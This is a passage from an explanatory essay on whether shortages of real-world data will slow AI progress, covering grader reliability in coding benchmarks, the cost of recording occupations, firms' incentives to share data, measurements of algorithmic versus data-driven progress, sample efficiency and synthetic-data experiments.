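His evidence, that maintainers would reject almost half of the code that automatic graders accept, comes from programming, where work is unusually easy to check. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, who decide which code changes their projects accept, to review 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. The main analysis covered changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted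 years before, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change, and approved only 68% of the human-written ones. After METR adjusts for this strictness, the rejection rate for the AI changes is still roughly half. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. Some rejected changes were badly written, while others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the problem.

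METR doesn't claim that its finding reveals a fundamental limit. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and each had one attempt, without the chance a human programmer would have to respond to criticism. OpenAI warns that automatic tests written for one change may reject other valid solutions, although METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked.

One reply to Reed is that companies can build better graders. The coding company Cognition had more than 20 maintainers write down what they would require before accepting a change to their own projects for a newer benchmark, FrontierCode. They spent over 40 hours on each task. Cognition reports in *Introducing FrontierCode* that its grading passes bad solutions 81% less often than the grading of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark.

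Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version of the benchmark with more criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 led at the October launch with 45.5%. Scores are weighted totals of criteria, not the percentage of a model's changes that maintainers would accept.

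The benchmark weakens Reed's argument by showing that experts can put much of their judgement into a form that a grader can apply. The labour isn't prohibitive, since 1,000 tasks for one occupation, at 40 hours each, would take twenty people about a year. But the best model at the launch earned less than half the available marks, even though the field has more training data than any other. Nobody can tell from the criteria alone whether meeting them predicts success at work. Programmers can check this by submitting the code to a project, but the equivalent check takes far longer in many other occupations.

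### Information that only a market produces

Reed's more fundamental objection, which he calls speculative, is that some information doesn't exist until people make choices, so no simulator could contain it, however intelligent.

Reed calls this point Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. In 1945, Hayek argued that no central planner could collect all the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among millions of people and much of it concerns local and temporary circumstances. Prices, he argued, let people act on this knowledge without anyone knowing all of it. Hayek later described competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. Reed needs this later idea because an AI company with enough cameras might collect scattered knowledge, but it couldn't collect customers' views on a product if they don't know whether they want it until they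 see it on sale at a given price. In a footnote, Reed passes on a correction that Ludwig von Mises made the argument first.

He illustrates it with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make his plan useless within about five minutes.

But human beings face the same limit. A restaurateur doesn't know what her customers will order before she opens, so she watches what sells and changes the menu. An AI could do the same if it learned from the first weeks of trade as quickly as she does. Reed anticipates this reply and responds with his question about how researchers would develop an AI that learns this quickly.

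His market argument also applies more to some jobs than to others, because product designers and chief executives have to discover what people want, while payroll clerks mostly don't. It is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that a data centre could produce a superhuman chief executive than to the claim that it could produce a competent clerk.

Markets also react to whoever enters them, as when a restaurant's rivals change their prices in response to its own. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) studies a simple version of this problem, in which the rule that Oh and colleagues discovered in single-player settings has to work beside a teammate who is also learning, so each learner keeps changing the other's task. A learning method could do well on thousands of single-player digital tasks without ever facing this problem.

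### The cost of recording every occupation

Davidson thinks companies could gather the real-world data quickly if everyone cooperated. For each job, a thousand people would record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras for four months. That would capture about 333 years of experience, or roughly eight full careers.

The wages can be estimated, purely as an illustration. Assume 690 working hours per person, $50 an hour, and 923 occupations, the number that the US database O*NET describes in detail:

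1,000 people × 690 hours × 923 occupations × $50 ≈ $32 billion

That is about $35 million per occupation. At $150 an hour, the rate OpenAI reportedly paid former bankers, the total would be about $96 billion. The figure could be lower, because most of these people would be doing their jobs anyway and might accept a supplement instead of a second full wage. It could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out the cost of equipment, storage, labelling and getting consent from everyone who appears on camera.

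Davidson's plan, which would yield 690,000 hours of recordings per occupation, assumes that AI has already become a very efficient learner. Reed's guess for programming was tens of billions of hours, and even 20 billion is about 29,000 times what the plan would yield. With today's methods, the recordings would probably be far too few for most jobs.

Even an efficient learner would miss what recordings of work leave out. A camera records that a loan officer turned down an application, but not the remark that made her suspicious. She could explain her reasons aloud, though people often can't say how they reached a judgement. Recordings of an accountant from June to September might not include the preparation of a year-end report.

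Rare events are a bigger problem. If a worker meets a certain emergency once in 1,000 years of work, 333 years of recordings have only about a 28% chance of including it. But 100,000 workers would face about 100 such emergencies a year, so a company with access to incident reports, or with a widely deployed system, would have many more examples.

Some results also arrive long after the four months end. The loan may default in three years, and a weakness in a contract may appear only when the parties go to court. Reed's first premise is about practice, not watching, and an AI that has watched a thousand people do a job has seen their mistakes but not its own. Davidson makes some allowance for this, as he expects AI to learn highly specific roles more slowly, by shadowing the one person who does the job.

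In a footnote, Reed considers a similar plan in which Anthropic builds factories and hires workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks this may well happen, but that the expense and the need to operate in the real economy would determine how fast it proceeds.

### Why firms might sell their data or keep it

Old files could supply many of the rare cases and late results, but they belong to firms that may refuse to share them. Davidson considers firms' willingness to share a bigger uncertainty than the time needed for recording. A firm's private data often gives it an advantage over competitors, which it would lose if an AI company trained on that data and sold the resulting model to everyone. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data.

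Davidson's first answer is that an AI company could pay a firm more than its expected future profits, perhaps in the AI company's own shares, and still gain. This is because the firm's data could create far more value across the whole economy than the firm could earn from it alone. But chief executives may want to keep running their businesses, and firms have a reason to exaggerate what their data is worth.

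They may also hold out for a better deal. In a footnote in the Forethought newsletter, Davidson imagines a sandwich industry made up of Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp. The table shows yearly profits, assuming firms in the same position share equally.

| Firms that sell their data | Industry profit | Profit of each seller | Profit of each firm that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | – | $1 |
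| Two | $5 | $0.50 | $4 |
| All three | $9 | $3 | – |

All three would gain by selling. But if two have already sold, the third makes $4 by refusing and only $3 by joining them. Each would like to be the last one left, so perhaps nobody sells.

A contract that takes effect only if all three sign would solve this version of the problem. A firm that refused would be left with $1, because the deal would fail. The other two would have no reason to sell without it, since together they would make $1 instead of $2. The example also depends on each firm owning something that the others can't replace. An AI company that wants its AI to learn bookkeeping needs records from only some accountancy firms, so no single firm has much power to hold out. That power is greatest where a few firms own unique data, as in advanced chipmaking.

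Davidson puts more weight on a second answer, that a firm could let the AI company train a model on the firm's data for the firm's use alone. The firm would keep its advantage, now held in an AI instead of in its employees. Learning would be slower than if many firms pooled their data, and the deal could still fail because firms may not trust the AI company to honour it and employees may resist training their replacements. Davidson thinks the law is a weaker obstacle, because firms already share sensitive data with cloud providers and could keep the training inside their own systems. He accepts that heavily regulated industries might see real delays.

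Davidson relies on competition to overcome the remaining resistance to AI, since firms would struggle to hold out once a competitor had adopted it. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* objects to this step, complaining that people dismiss court cases, regulation, old computer systems and political opposition with a vague remark about "competitive pressures", although each takes time to resolve and better models don't remove them. Davidson limits his one-year guess to competitive industries, which leaves out many hospitals, schools and government offices.

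The exclusive deals also bring Davidson's view closer to Reed's. Reed concludes that the missing data will come through deployment, and a model that learns inside one firm from that firm's data is already being deployed there. They still disagree about speed. Davidson imagines a fast learner entering thousands of firms at once, while Reed expects slow work with one customer after another. Reed also suggests that AI companies may do better to take over whole lines of business and generate the data themselves.

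Reed credits Bradley with raising another difficulty, that jobs may change as AI spreads. If AI takes over routine insurance claims, for example, human staff will mostly handle disputed ones, and recordings from the year before will show a job that few people still do. An AI company would then need new data from firms that had already adopted AI.

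## Measurements of how much past progress came from data

Davidson expects better learning algorithms to make up for missing data, and Reed doubts it. Researchers have tried to measure what made each generation of AI models better than the last, and their results offer some evidence on this question. If the improvements came mostly from new algorithms rather than better data, they are stronger evidence that a large AI workforce could make further progress by searching for more algorithms.

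Researchers usually measure progress with the compute multiplier. If a new method matches an old one's performance with a third of the computation, its multiplier is 3. Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected the published estimates, which are very uncertain and mostly concern pretraining. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 3× a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5× to 64×. In 2025, Aaron Scher guessed 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Ho now guesses about 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to support a long trend.

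Such estimates split progress into computation and everything else. People often call the rest "algorithmic progress", but it includes better data. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could account for it. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so a gain of 10× a year would mean about a millionfold improvement between two models with fairly similar designs.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that a large part of the remainder is data. He pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, and he credited Qwen3's larger and better-targeted datasets. He compared the trend to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century, because newer models have had much more practice at work that resembles the tests. He acknowledged some important algorithmic advances,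 chiefly RL on tasks with checkable answers, but noted that RL depends on its datasets too. He based his argument on experience, without detailed measurements, and suggested testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of computation.

### Seven years of recipes and datasets

Patel and his collaborators ran much the same test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The first dataset, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, contains pages from scrapes of the whole web that a trained classifier picked as most likely to improve a model.

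The team trained all 49 combinations from scratch with 3.16 × 10^18 operations each. To see how the gains changed with scale, they also trained models at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations, with at least three runs per point. At every budget they looked for the best balance between model size and number of tokens. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice.

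Each multiplier is the compute budget at which the old recipe or dataset reached a given score, divided by the smallest budget at which the new one matched it. At 10^19 operations, moving from 2019 to 2025 data gave a multiplier of 12.0×, or 1.51× a year, and moving from the 2019 to the 2025 model recipe gave 3.7×, or 1.24× a year.

They also asked whether a new recipe needs new data to work. They fitted the 49 scores with a simple sum:

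score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the dataset

The sum of the recipe and data gains explained 88% of the variance. The other 12% comes from noise and any interaction between the two, so the team concluded that the gains are mostly independent.

Another of their figures fits this conclusion less well. Independent gains in computation should multiply, which would give 12.0 × 3.7, about 44×. But when the team compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, the gain was 1.57× a year, which compounds to only about 15×. This implies that someone who already had the 2025 data would gain about 1.25× from the 2025 recipe, and someone who already had the recipe would gain about 4× from the data. Some mismatch is expected because the multipliers are noisy and depend on which score serves as the reference. Data contributed more either way, but the exact ratio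 of 3.24 between the two gains deserves little weight.

The models were also tiny. Their budget of 10^19 operations is a ten-millionth of 10^26, which Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives as an upper limit for most of the Claude models released in 2026. Careful filtering helps a small model because it has little capacity to waste on mediocre text. A large model can absorb such text, and heavy filtering would make it train on the same pages many times, which may do more harm than good. Small runs also miss what Patel's team considers the main contribution of model research, which was to make huge training runs possible. Methods that stop a run from collapsing, or that spread it across thousands of chips, show almost no benefit in small runs, which don't need them.

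The most telling result about domain data is the Pile's anomalously poor performance. The dataset has 22 sources, including medical papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, yet it did much worse on OLMES than OpenWebText. The team attributes this to OLMES mostly testing English web prose, so training on patents does little to raise a model's score. They expect the Pile to overtake the much smaller OpenWebText at larger scales. A test on contracts or clinical notes might have ranked the two differently even at the scale tested.

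Most of the datasets are selections from the same web scrape, Common Crawl. The 12.0× gain therefore came from choosing better among pages that people had already written, and none of it came from paid experts, RL environments or synthetic data. Companies can gain only a limited amount this way because the stock of pages is finite.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that many of these improvements look like ones automated researchers could find by themselves. They could train small models on different selections of text, compare the scores and keep the best selection. Patel's team accepts the point, so automated research could still speed up progress even if data drove it in the past. Like Rein's reply to Bradley, Greenblatt's is strongest where the data is already available, as in filtering. Even there, the AI would need a test that measures the right things, and the filter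 that works best on small models may not work best on large ones.

### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives a different explanation for the estimates of fast progress. It compares a modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older network design that reads text one step at a time. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplied its advantage by about 2.6. At the scale of a real language model, using a Transformer instead of an LSTM is equivalent to having thousands of times more computation, even with no further improvement to the Transformer's design.

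Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at about 6,930×. Changes whose benefit grows with scale account for 2,700× of that, or 89% on a logarithmic scale. Most of this scale-dependent gain comes from the switch to the Transformer and from the "Chinchilla" rebalancing, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, which gave models more training tokens for their size. The other changes added little. If this is right, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from a few older inventions whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips.

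Ho takes the result seriously but warns that the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and below 10^17 for the LSTM, while the conclusions concern 10^23. He also notes that models' abilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training computation. Scale can't explain that improvement, which he thinks probably came from better data.

The results from Gundlach's team and Patel's team conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams measured performance differently. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a total gain of about 22,000× for the period, so the algorithms that Gundlach's team tested account for all but a factor of 3.2. That remaining factor would have to include the gains from better data selection, better tokenizers and many small inventions. Patel's team found a 12.0× gain from data in only six years.

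### Why prediction error and test scores disagree

Gundlach and colleagues measured loss, the error a model makes when it predicts text. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one takes the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, takes the negative logarithm and averages over the text:

loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p_t*

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *p_t* is the probability the model gives to token *t*. If the model reads "earnings before interest and" and gives "taxes" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. If it gives 0.9, the token adds only 0.11.

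Loss is a precise measure, but it depends on the text used to measure it. A model has lower loss on text similar to its training data, so comparing datasets by loss tends to favor the one that most resembles the test text. Researchers who study algorithms through loss usually avoid this problem by training every model on the same data, but then they can't measure gains from better data. Patel's team varied the data, so they had to use test scores instead.

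Test scores have the opposite bias. If a filter removes celebrity gossip and keeps pages that read like textbooks, the model may get worse at predicting the web as a whole but better at multiple-choice science questions. This would count as progress when measured by test scores but as a step back when measured by loss. The two measures can diverge even when the data stays the same. In Patel's experiment, the NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2 on OLMES at the largest budget, though it predicted unseen educational web pages better. Noise in the test may explain part of that.

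Within a single training recipe, loss and training budget both predict task performance well. Du (2024) found that models of different sizes with the same loss do equally well on many tasks, provided that the dataset, tokenizer and architecture stay fixed. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) could predict accuracy on several benchmarks directly from the training budget, as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed the same. These relationships no longer hold when researchers change the data, which is the change in question here.

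So Gundlach's small remainder doesn't show that data mattered little to what models can do, and Patel's 12.0× doesn't show that data made models much better at predicting text in general. Test scores are closer than text prediction to what an employer would care about, but doing well on ten easy benchmarks is still very different from doing a job.

### Equal pretraining, unequal ability

Both experiments stop at pretraining. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that show how much progress came after pretraining. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed using loss as a shared measure for limiting the pace of AI development. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and objected that loss does not account for RL.

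*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and a Chinese report, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), give the figures behind the objection. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
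| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so losses are comparable only within a company. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had by far the best pretraining of the four OpenAI models, yet it scored only 10 points above GPT-4o and 12 below o3.

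Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits RL with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Some of the gain also comes from o1 and o3 reasoning at length before they answer, which uses more computation per question. RL also could not have produced the gain without pretraining, because it builds on successes that pretraining first makes possible.

The trend over time supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies turned to RL. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped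 up later because it adopted large-scale RL later, not because AI agents were helping with research, as many people believe. That would explain why each company sped up only once.

This matters for both sides of the argument about data, because RL is an algorithm but also needs tasks and verifiers. The switch to RL looks like the sort of invention that Davidson expects AI researchers to make more often. According to 机器之心, Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments. A graph of loss against capability can show that the gain came after pretraining, but not how much of it came from the environments and how much from the method. Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent capability growth doesn't separate the two either, if he uses the term in the usual way for everything except computation.

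Pretraining has since become a large source of progress again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's record as showing that pretraining barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5, and then improved a lot from GPT-5.3 onwards. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

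The cause of the steep line is uncertain. Another pseudonymous writer, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the line is steep partly because of this delay, and it may flatten. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI trends, worries that the shape could be an artefact of the measurement. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and the company admits that the sample is small. The record therefore shows how well models predict software, the field with the most data, and may be a poor guide to their grasp of other fields.

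### How quickly open models catch up

In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel cites how quickly rivals catch up as further evidence that data drives progress. Epoch AI had found that models with public weights trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can send a closed model thousands of questions and train on the answers, a technique called distillation, but it can't obtain the model's training settings and small architectural tricks in the same way. Patel reasons that if those tricks drove progress, catching up would be harder than it is.

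Distillation does save a lot of computation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. But distillation copies the teacher's behaviour regardless of what produced it. If a company invents a much better learning algorithm and uses it to train a model that writes superb contracts, a rival that trains on those contracts will acquire some of the skill without seeing the algorithm. We would therefore expect rapid copying whether the leader got ahead through data or through algorithms, so it isn't evidence of which one was responsible.

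Followers also catch up quickly for other reasons. If the computation needed for a given ability falls severalfold each year, a company with fewer chips can reach last year's standard at a modest cost. Epoch AI says this partly explains how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months. It also cites Nathan Lambert's caution that distillation doesn't account for all of Chinese companies' catching up.

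The short lag suggests that domain data is hard to keep exclusive once a leading model has learned from it. The first company has to pay the experts, but later ones can buy part of the result through an ordinary customer account. This lowers the cost of spreading a skill across the industry and weakens the incentive to be the first to pay for it.

### Human and machine learning compared

Patel compares the 200 million words a person takes in by adulthood with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train a frontier model. His figure for people assumes 2,000 words an hour, which works out at about 15 hours a day for 18 years. He gives similar examples from physical skills. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the 16 years before that all count as practice, Patel estimates that Waymo's and Tesla's systems have used 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, or more. A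 person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of such demonstrations have not produced robots that can handle complex, open-ended work.

Comparing total data makes the model look less efficient than it is, because it learns far more subjects and languages than any person does. Data per skill is a fairer comparison, but Patel thinks the gap remains large there too. He says an educated adult doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while AI companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill. In RL, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would try once or twice.

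One objection is that evolution did the human equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result. The genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, and that each brain still has to learn its own connections from experience.

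That reply answers the objection, but it also gives Davidson some support. If the difference between a human learner and a language model fits into 3 gigabytes, then a far better learning method exists and has a fairly short description. Researchers may still not be able to find it, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years to search and tested each candidate over a whole life in the real world.

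The other common objection is that people also see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that counting this sensory input would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. He answers that blind and deaf people lack much of this input and are just as intelligent. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading may take in well under 200 million words.

This is hard to accept as a full answer. Blind people hear, deaf people see, and both move around and handle objects. Their intelligence shows that no single sense is essential, but it leaves open whether a mind could do without most of them at once. If sensory data does count, the gap between the person and the model shrinks to a hundredfold, assuming 100 billion tokens for the person and 10 trillion for the model.

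### What a larger model could save

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than any of them. Patel puts it at 100 trillion synapses, against about 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. Perhaps sheer size would close the gap. He replies that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data, and the claim follows from a standard scaling law:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

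*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens. DeepMind's researchers fitted the constants in their Chinchilla work and found exponents of about *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

Training takes computation roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. Suppose a company has a fixed budget and divides it in the best way. A small shift from parameters to data then makes no difference to the loss, which requires:

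*a* × *A*/*N*^*a* = *b* × *B*/*D*^*b*

The parameter term is therefore *b*/*a*, or 0.82, times the data term. Now let *N* grow without limit. The parameter term vanishes, and the data term can rise to 1.82 times its old value before the loss gets any worse. Because the data term is proportional to 1/*D*^*b*, the company can divide its data by:

(1 + *b*/*a*)^(1/*b*) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

*A*, *B* and *E* cancel out, so the answer is the same for small and large models. Patel's figure of about ten corresponds to exponents of 0.3. A model 20 times as large, to match the brain's number of synapses, would need about 4.5 times less data. These figures are all far smaller than a gap of fifty thousand or a million.

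As Patel says, the derivation assumes a model with the best balance of size and data. Companies often train smaller models on much more data than that because they are cheaper to run. Patel's team estimates that these models use up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. At 100 times the ratio, the parameter term is about 3.4 times the data term, and by the same steps infinite size would cut the data by a factor of about 200. That factor is still far smaller than the gap in words. It is larger than the hundredfold gap that remains on the most generous count of sensory data, though no one can build a model of infinite size.

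The formula's exponents were measured on one family of training methods, and a new algorithm could change them. Suppose one raised *b* from 0.28 to 0.35 and left *B* alone. Training on about 25 billion tokens would then shrink the data term as much as 10 trillion did before, which is 400 times less data, with no need for a larger model. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers had an effect of this general kind, since it made loss fall faster as training grew. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve from today's models. Davidson's forecast depends on AI researchers finding a curve like the human one.

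Past progress gives little idea of how likely attempts to train models on less data are to succeed. Patel and Davidson both find it unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved. Ho and his co-authors tried to estimate whether software progress had mostly reduced the need for data or the need for parameters. Their main result suggested data, but the confidence intervals were very wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed it. Even a firm result would not have shown whether the improvement came from better algorithms or better-chosen data, since either can let a model learn from fewer tokens.

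## Experiments that replace human data in training

Researchers can test how well models learn with less human help by replacing one human contribution to training with machine output and measuring the difference. The record of past progress can't show this. Experiments have replaced human text, demonstrations, judgements and choices of training data. Most of the models had learned from human text before the experiment, so the results usually show how much more human data a model needs, not whether it could do without any.

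### Human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI warned in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that language models might exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated the stock of public human text at roughly 300 trillion tokens and forecast that training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if companies trained models on more tokens than makes the best use of training compute.

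That period has begun without an obvious crisis. One reason is that models have improved without enormous training runs. Kaplan says most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and the Chinchilla balance is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a run of that size would use:

√(20 × 10^26 / 6) ≈ 18 trillion tokens

At 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, it would use about 180 trillion tokens, still less than the estimated stock, but high-quality text is much scarcer. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) argues that data is replacing computation as the limit on frontier pretraining, because the supply of high-quality human text can't keep up with the growth in computing power. *It's All Training* (2026) adds that some website owners now try to keep their pages out of training sets,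 and that many leading companies supplement web text with text from their own models.

Training on model-written text risks model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the last one's output and gets worse. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse typically appears within a few generations if training includes too little fresh real data. Suppose an unusual clause appears in one contract in 1,000, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 new contracts. There is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none contains the clause. If none does, a model trained only on those contracts would never see the clause, and neither would later models trained the same way. The contracts would still look normal because the common clauses would survive.

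*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that variety inevitably disappears if synthetic data replaces the old data in every generation, however capable the model is. Models can remain stable if developers keep the real data and add synthetic data to it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an opposing proof, by Dohmatob and colleagues, that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. But this proof and the stability result partly concern different failures. Dohmatob and colleagues count it as collapse if adding more data stops improving the model, whereas the stability result only rules out errors that grow without limit.

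Much of this theory also assumes that nobody checks the output. A verifier adds information from outside the model by rejecting wrong answers, but it can't restore a clause that the model has stopped writing.

Real training runs have so far gone better than the theory might suggest. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on web pages, synthetic text or mixtures of the two. The synthetic text was either web pages rewritten by a 7-billion-parameter model or new textbook chapters written by it. Models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained on the web, and those trained only on textbooks did notably worse. But on large training budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web-only models 5 to 10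 times faster. The rewritten pages caused no visible collapse, while mixtures with textbooks showed some of the pattern the theory predicts. However, the experiment covered only one generation, and collapse builds up over several.

The speed-up is probably smaller for a company that already selects its data well. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with an unfiltered web crawl, and they liken rewriting a messy page in Wikipedia's style to aggressive filtering. Patel's team got a large gain just from choosing better pages.

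Studies disagree on whether larger models benefit more from synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated a high share of it less well, but in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best share rose from about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters to about 25% for one with 6 billion. A scarcity of real text may explain the difference. *Continually self-improving AI* compared synthetic text with repeating the same real documents, which helps less each time, while Kang and colleagues compared it with a large supply of web pages. *Generating Pretraining Tokens* also found a large benefit when real text was scarce. For a 400-million-parameter model with only 0.8 billion tokens of real text, synthetic text based on those tokens was worth 5.2 times as much as repeating them.

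*It's All Training* goes further and trains models only on synthetic text. Language models turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. A 600-million-parameter model trained on this text scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than an identical model trained on Wikipedia itself, even after the Wikipedia model had extra training on conversations and exam questions. The method also improved a specialised model for telecommunications. These results are encouraging for fields that have plenty of documents but few worked examples. But the models that wrote the text had learned from human text and from a frontier model's answers, so they could add human knowledge that the articles didn't contain. The resulting models were also weak on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, which so small a set of articles doesn't cover.

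Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed even this indirect help. They started two small networks from random numbers. The first writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and the second learns to predict what the programs will output. The first network gets a higher reward for programs that extend what the second has recently been learning, because rewarding unpredictable output would have encouraged random noise. The second network never trained on human text, images or audio, yet it got steadily better at predicting all three as self-play continued.

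Cowsik and colleagues explain this by splitting the data term of the scaling law in two:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D_c*^*b* + *C*/*D_u*^*g*

Here *D_u* is the supply of universal patterns, such as copying and nesting, which appear in many kinds of data and can be generated by programs without limit. *D_c* is the supply of contingent information, or facts about a particular world. Self-play increases *D_u* but not *D_c*, so it doesn't shrink the *B* term. The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and Cowsik and colleagues don't see the method as a replacement for natural data.

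Even a little real text seems more useful than artificial patterns. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested synthetic data as a warm-up before ordinary pretraining. With a fixed computing budget, training repeatedly on 100 million tokens of real text beat every synthetic programme. The warm-up helped when it took no computation away from real text, but this advantage disappeared once the model had a billion tokens of real text.

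Much of what a professional knows is contingent in this sense. No program can determine which loan terms a particular bank insists on, or how its credit committee reacts to an optimistic forecast. If a document records these facts, a model can rewrite it in many useful ways. Without such a document, the model may invent plausible details, and in a field without an automatic verifier, nothing would remove them from the training data.

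### Human demonstrations

Programs that play board games gave the first clear proof that a machine could do without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a human Go champion in 2016, started by imitating moves from human games. As *SPADE* (2026) recounts, AlphaZero then learned chess, shogi and Go from nothing but the rules. Its network looks at a position and estimates the probability *p_a* of choosing each move *a* and the expected result *v*. Before each move, a search tries out hundreds of continuations and arrives at better probabilities, *π_a*. When the game ends with result *z*, training reduces:

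(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π_a* ln *p_a*

The first part teaches the network to predict who will win, and the second teaches it to choose the moves the search ranked highest. A better network makes the next search stronger, so the program keeps generating better examples to train on. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a leading chess program, after about four hours and played 44 million games in nine hours of training.

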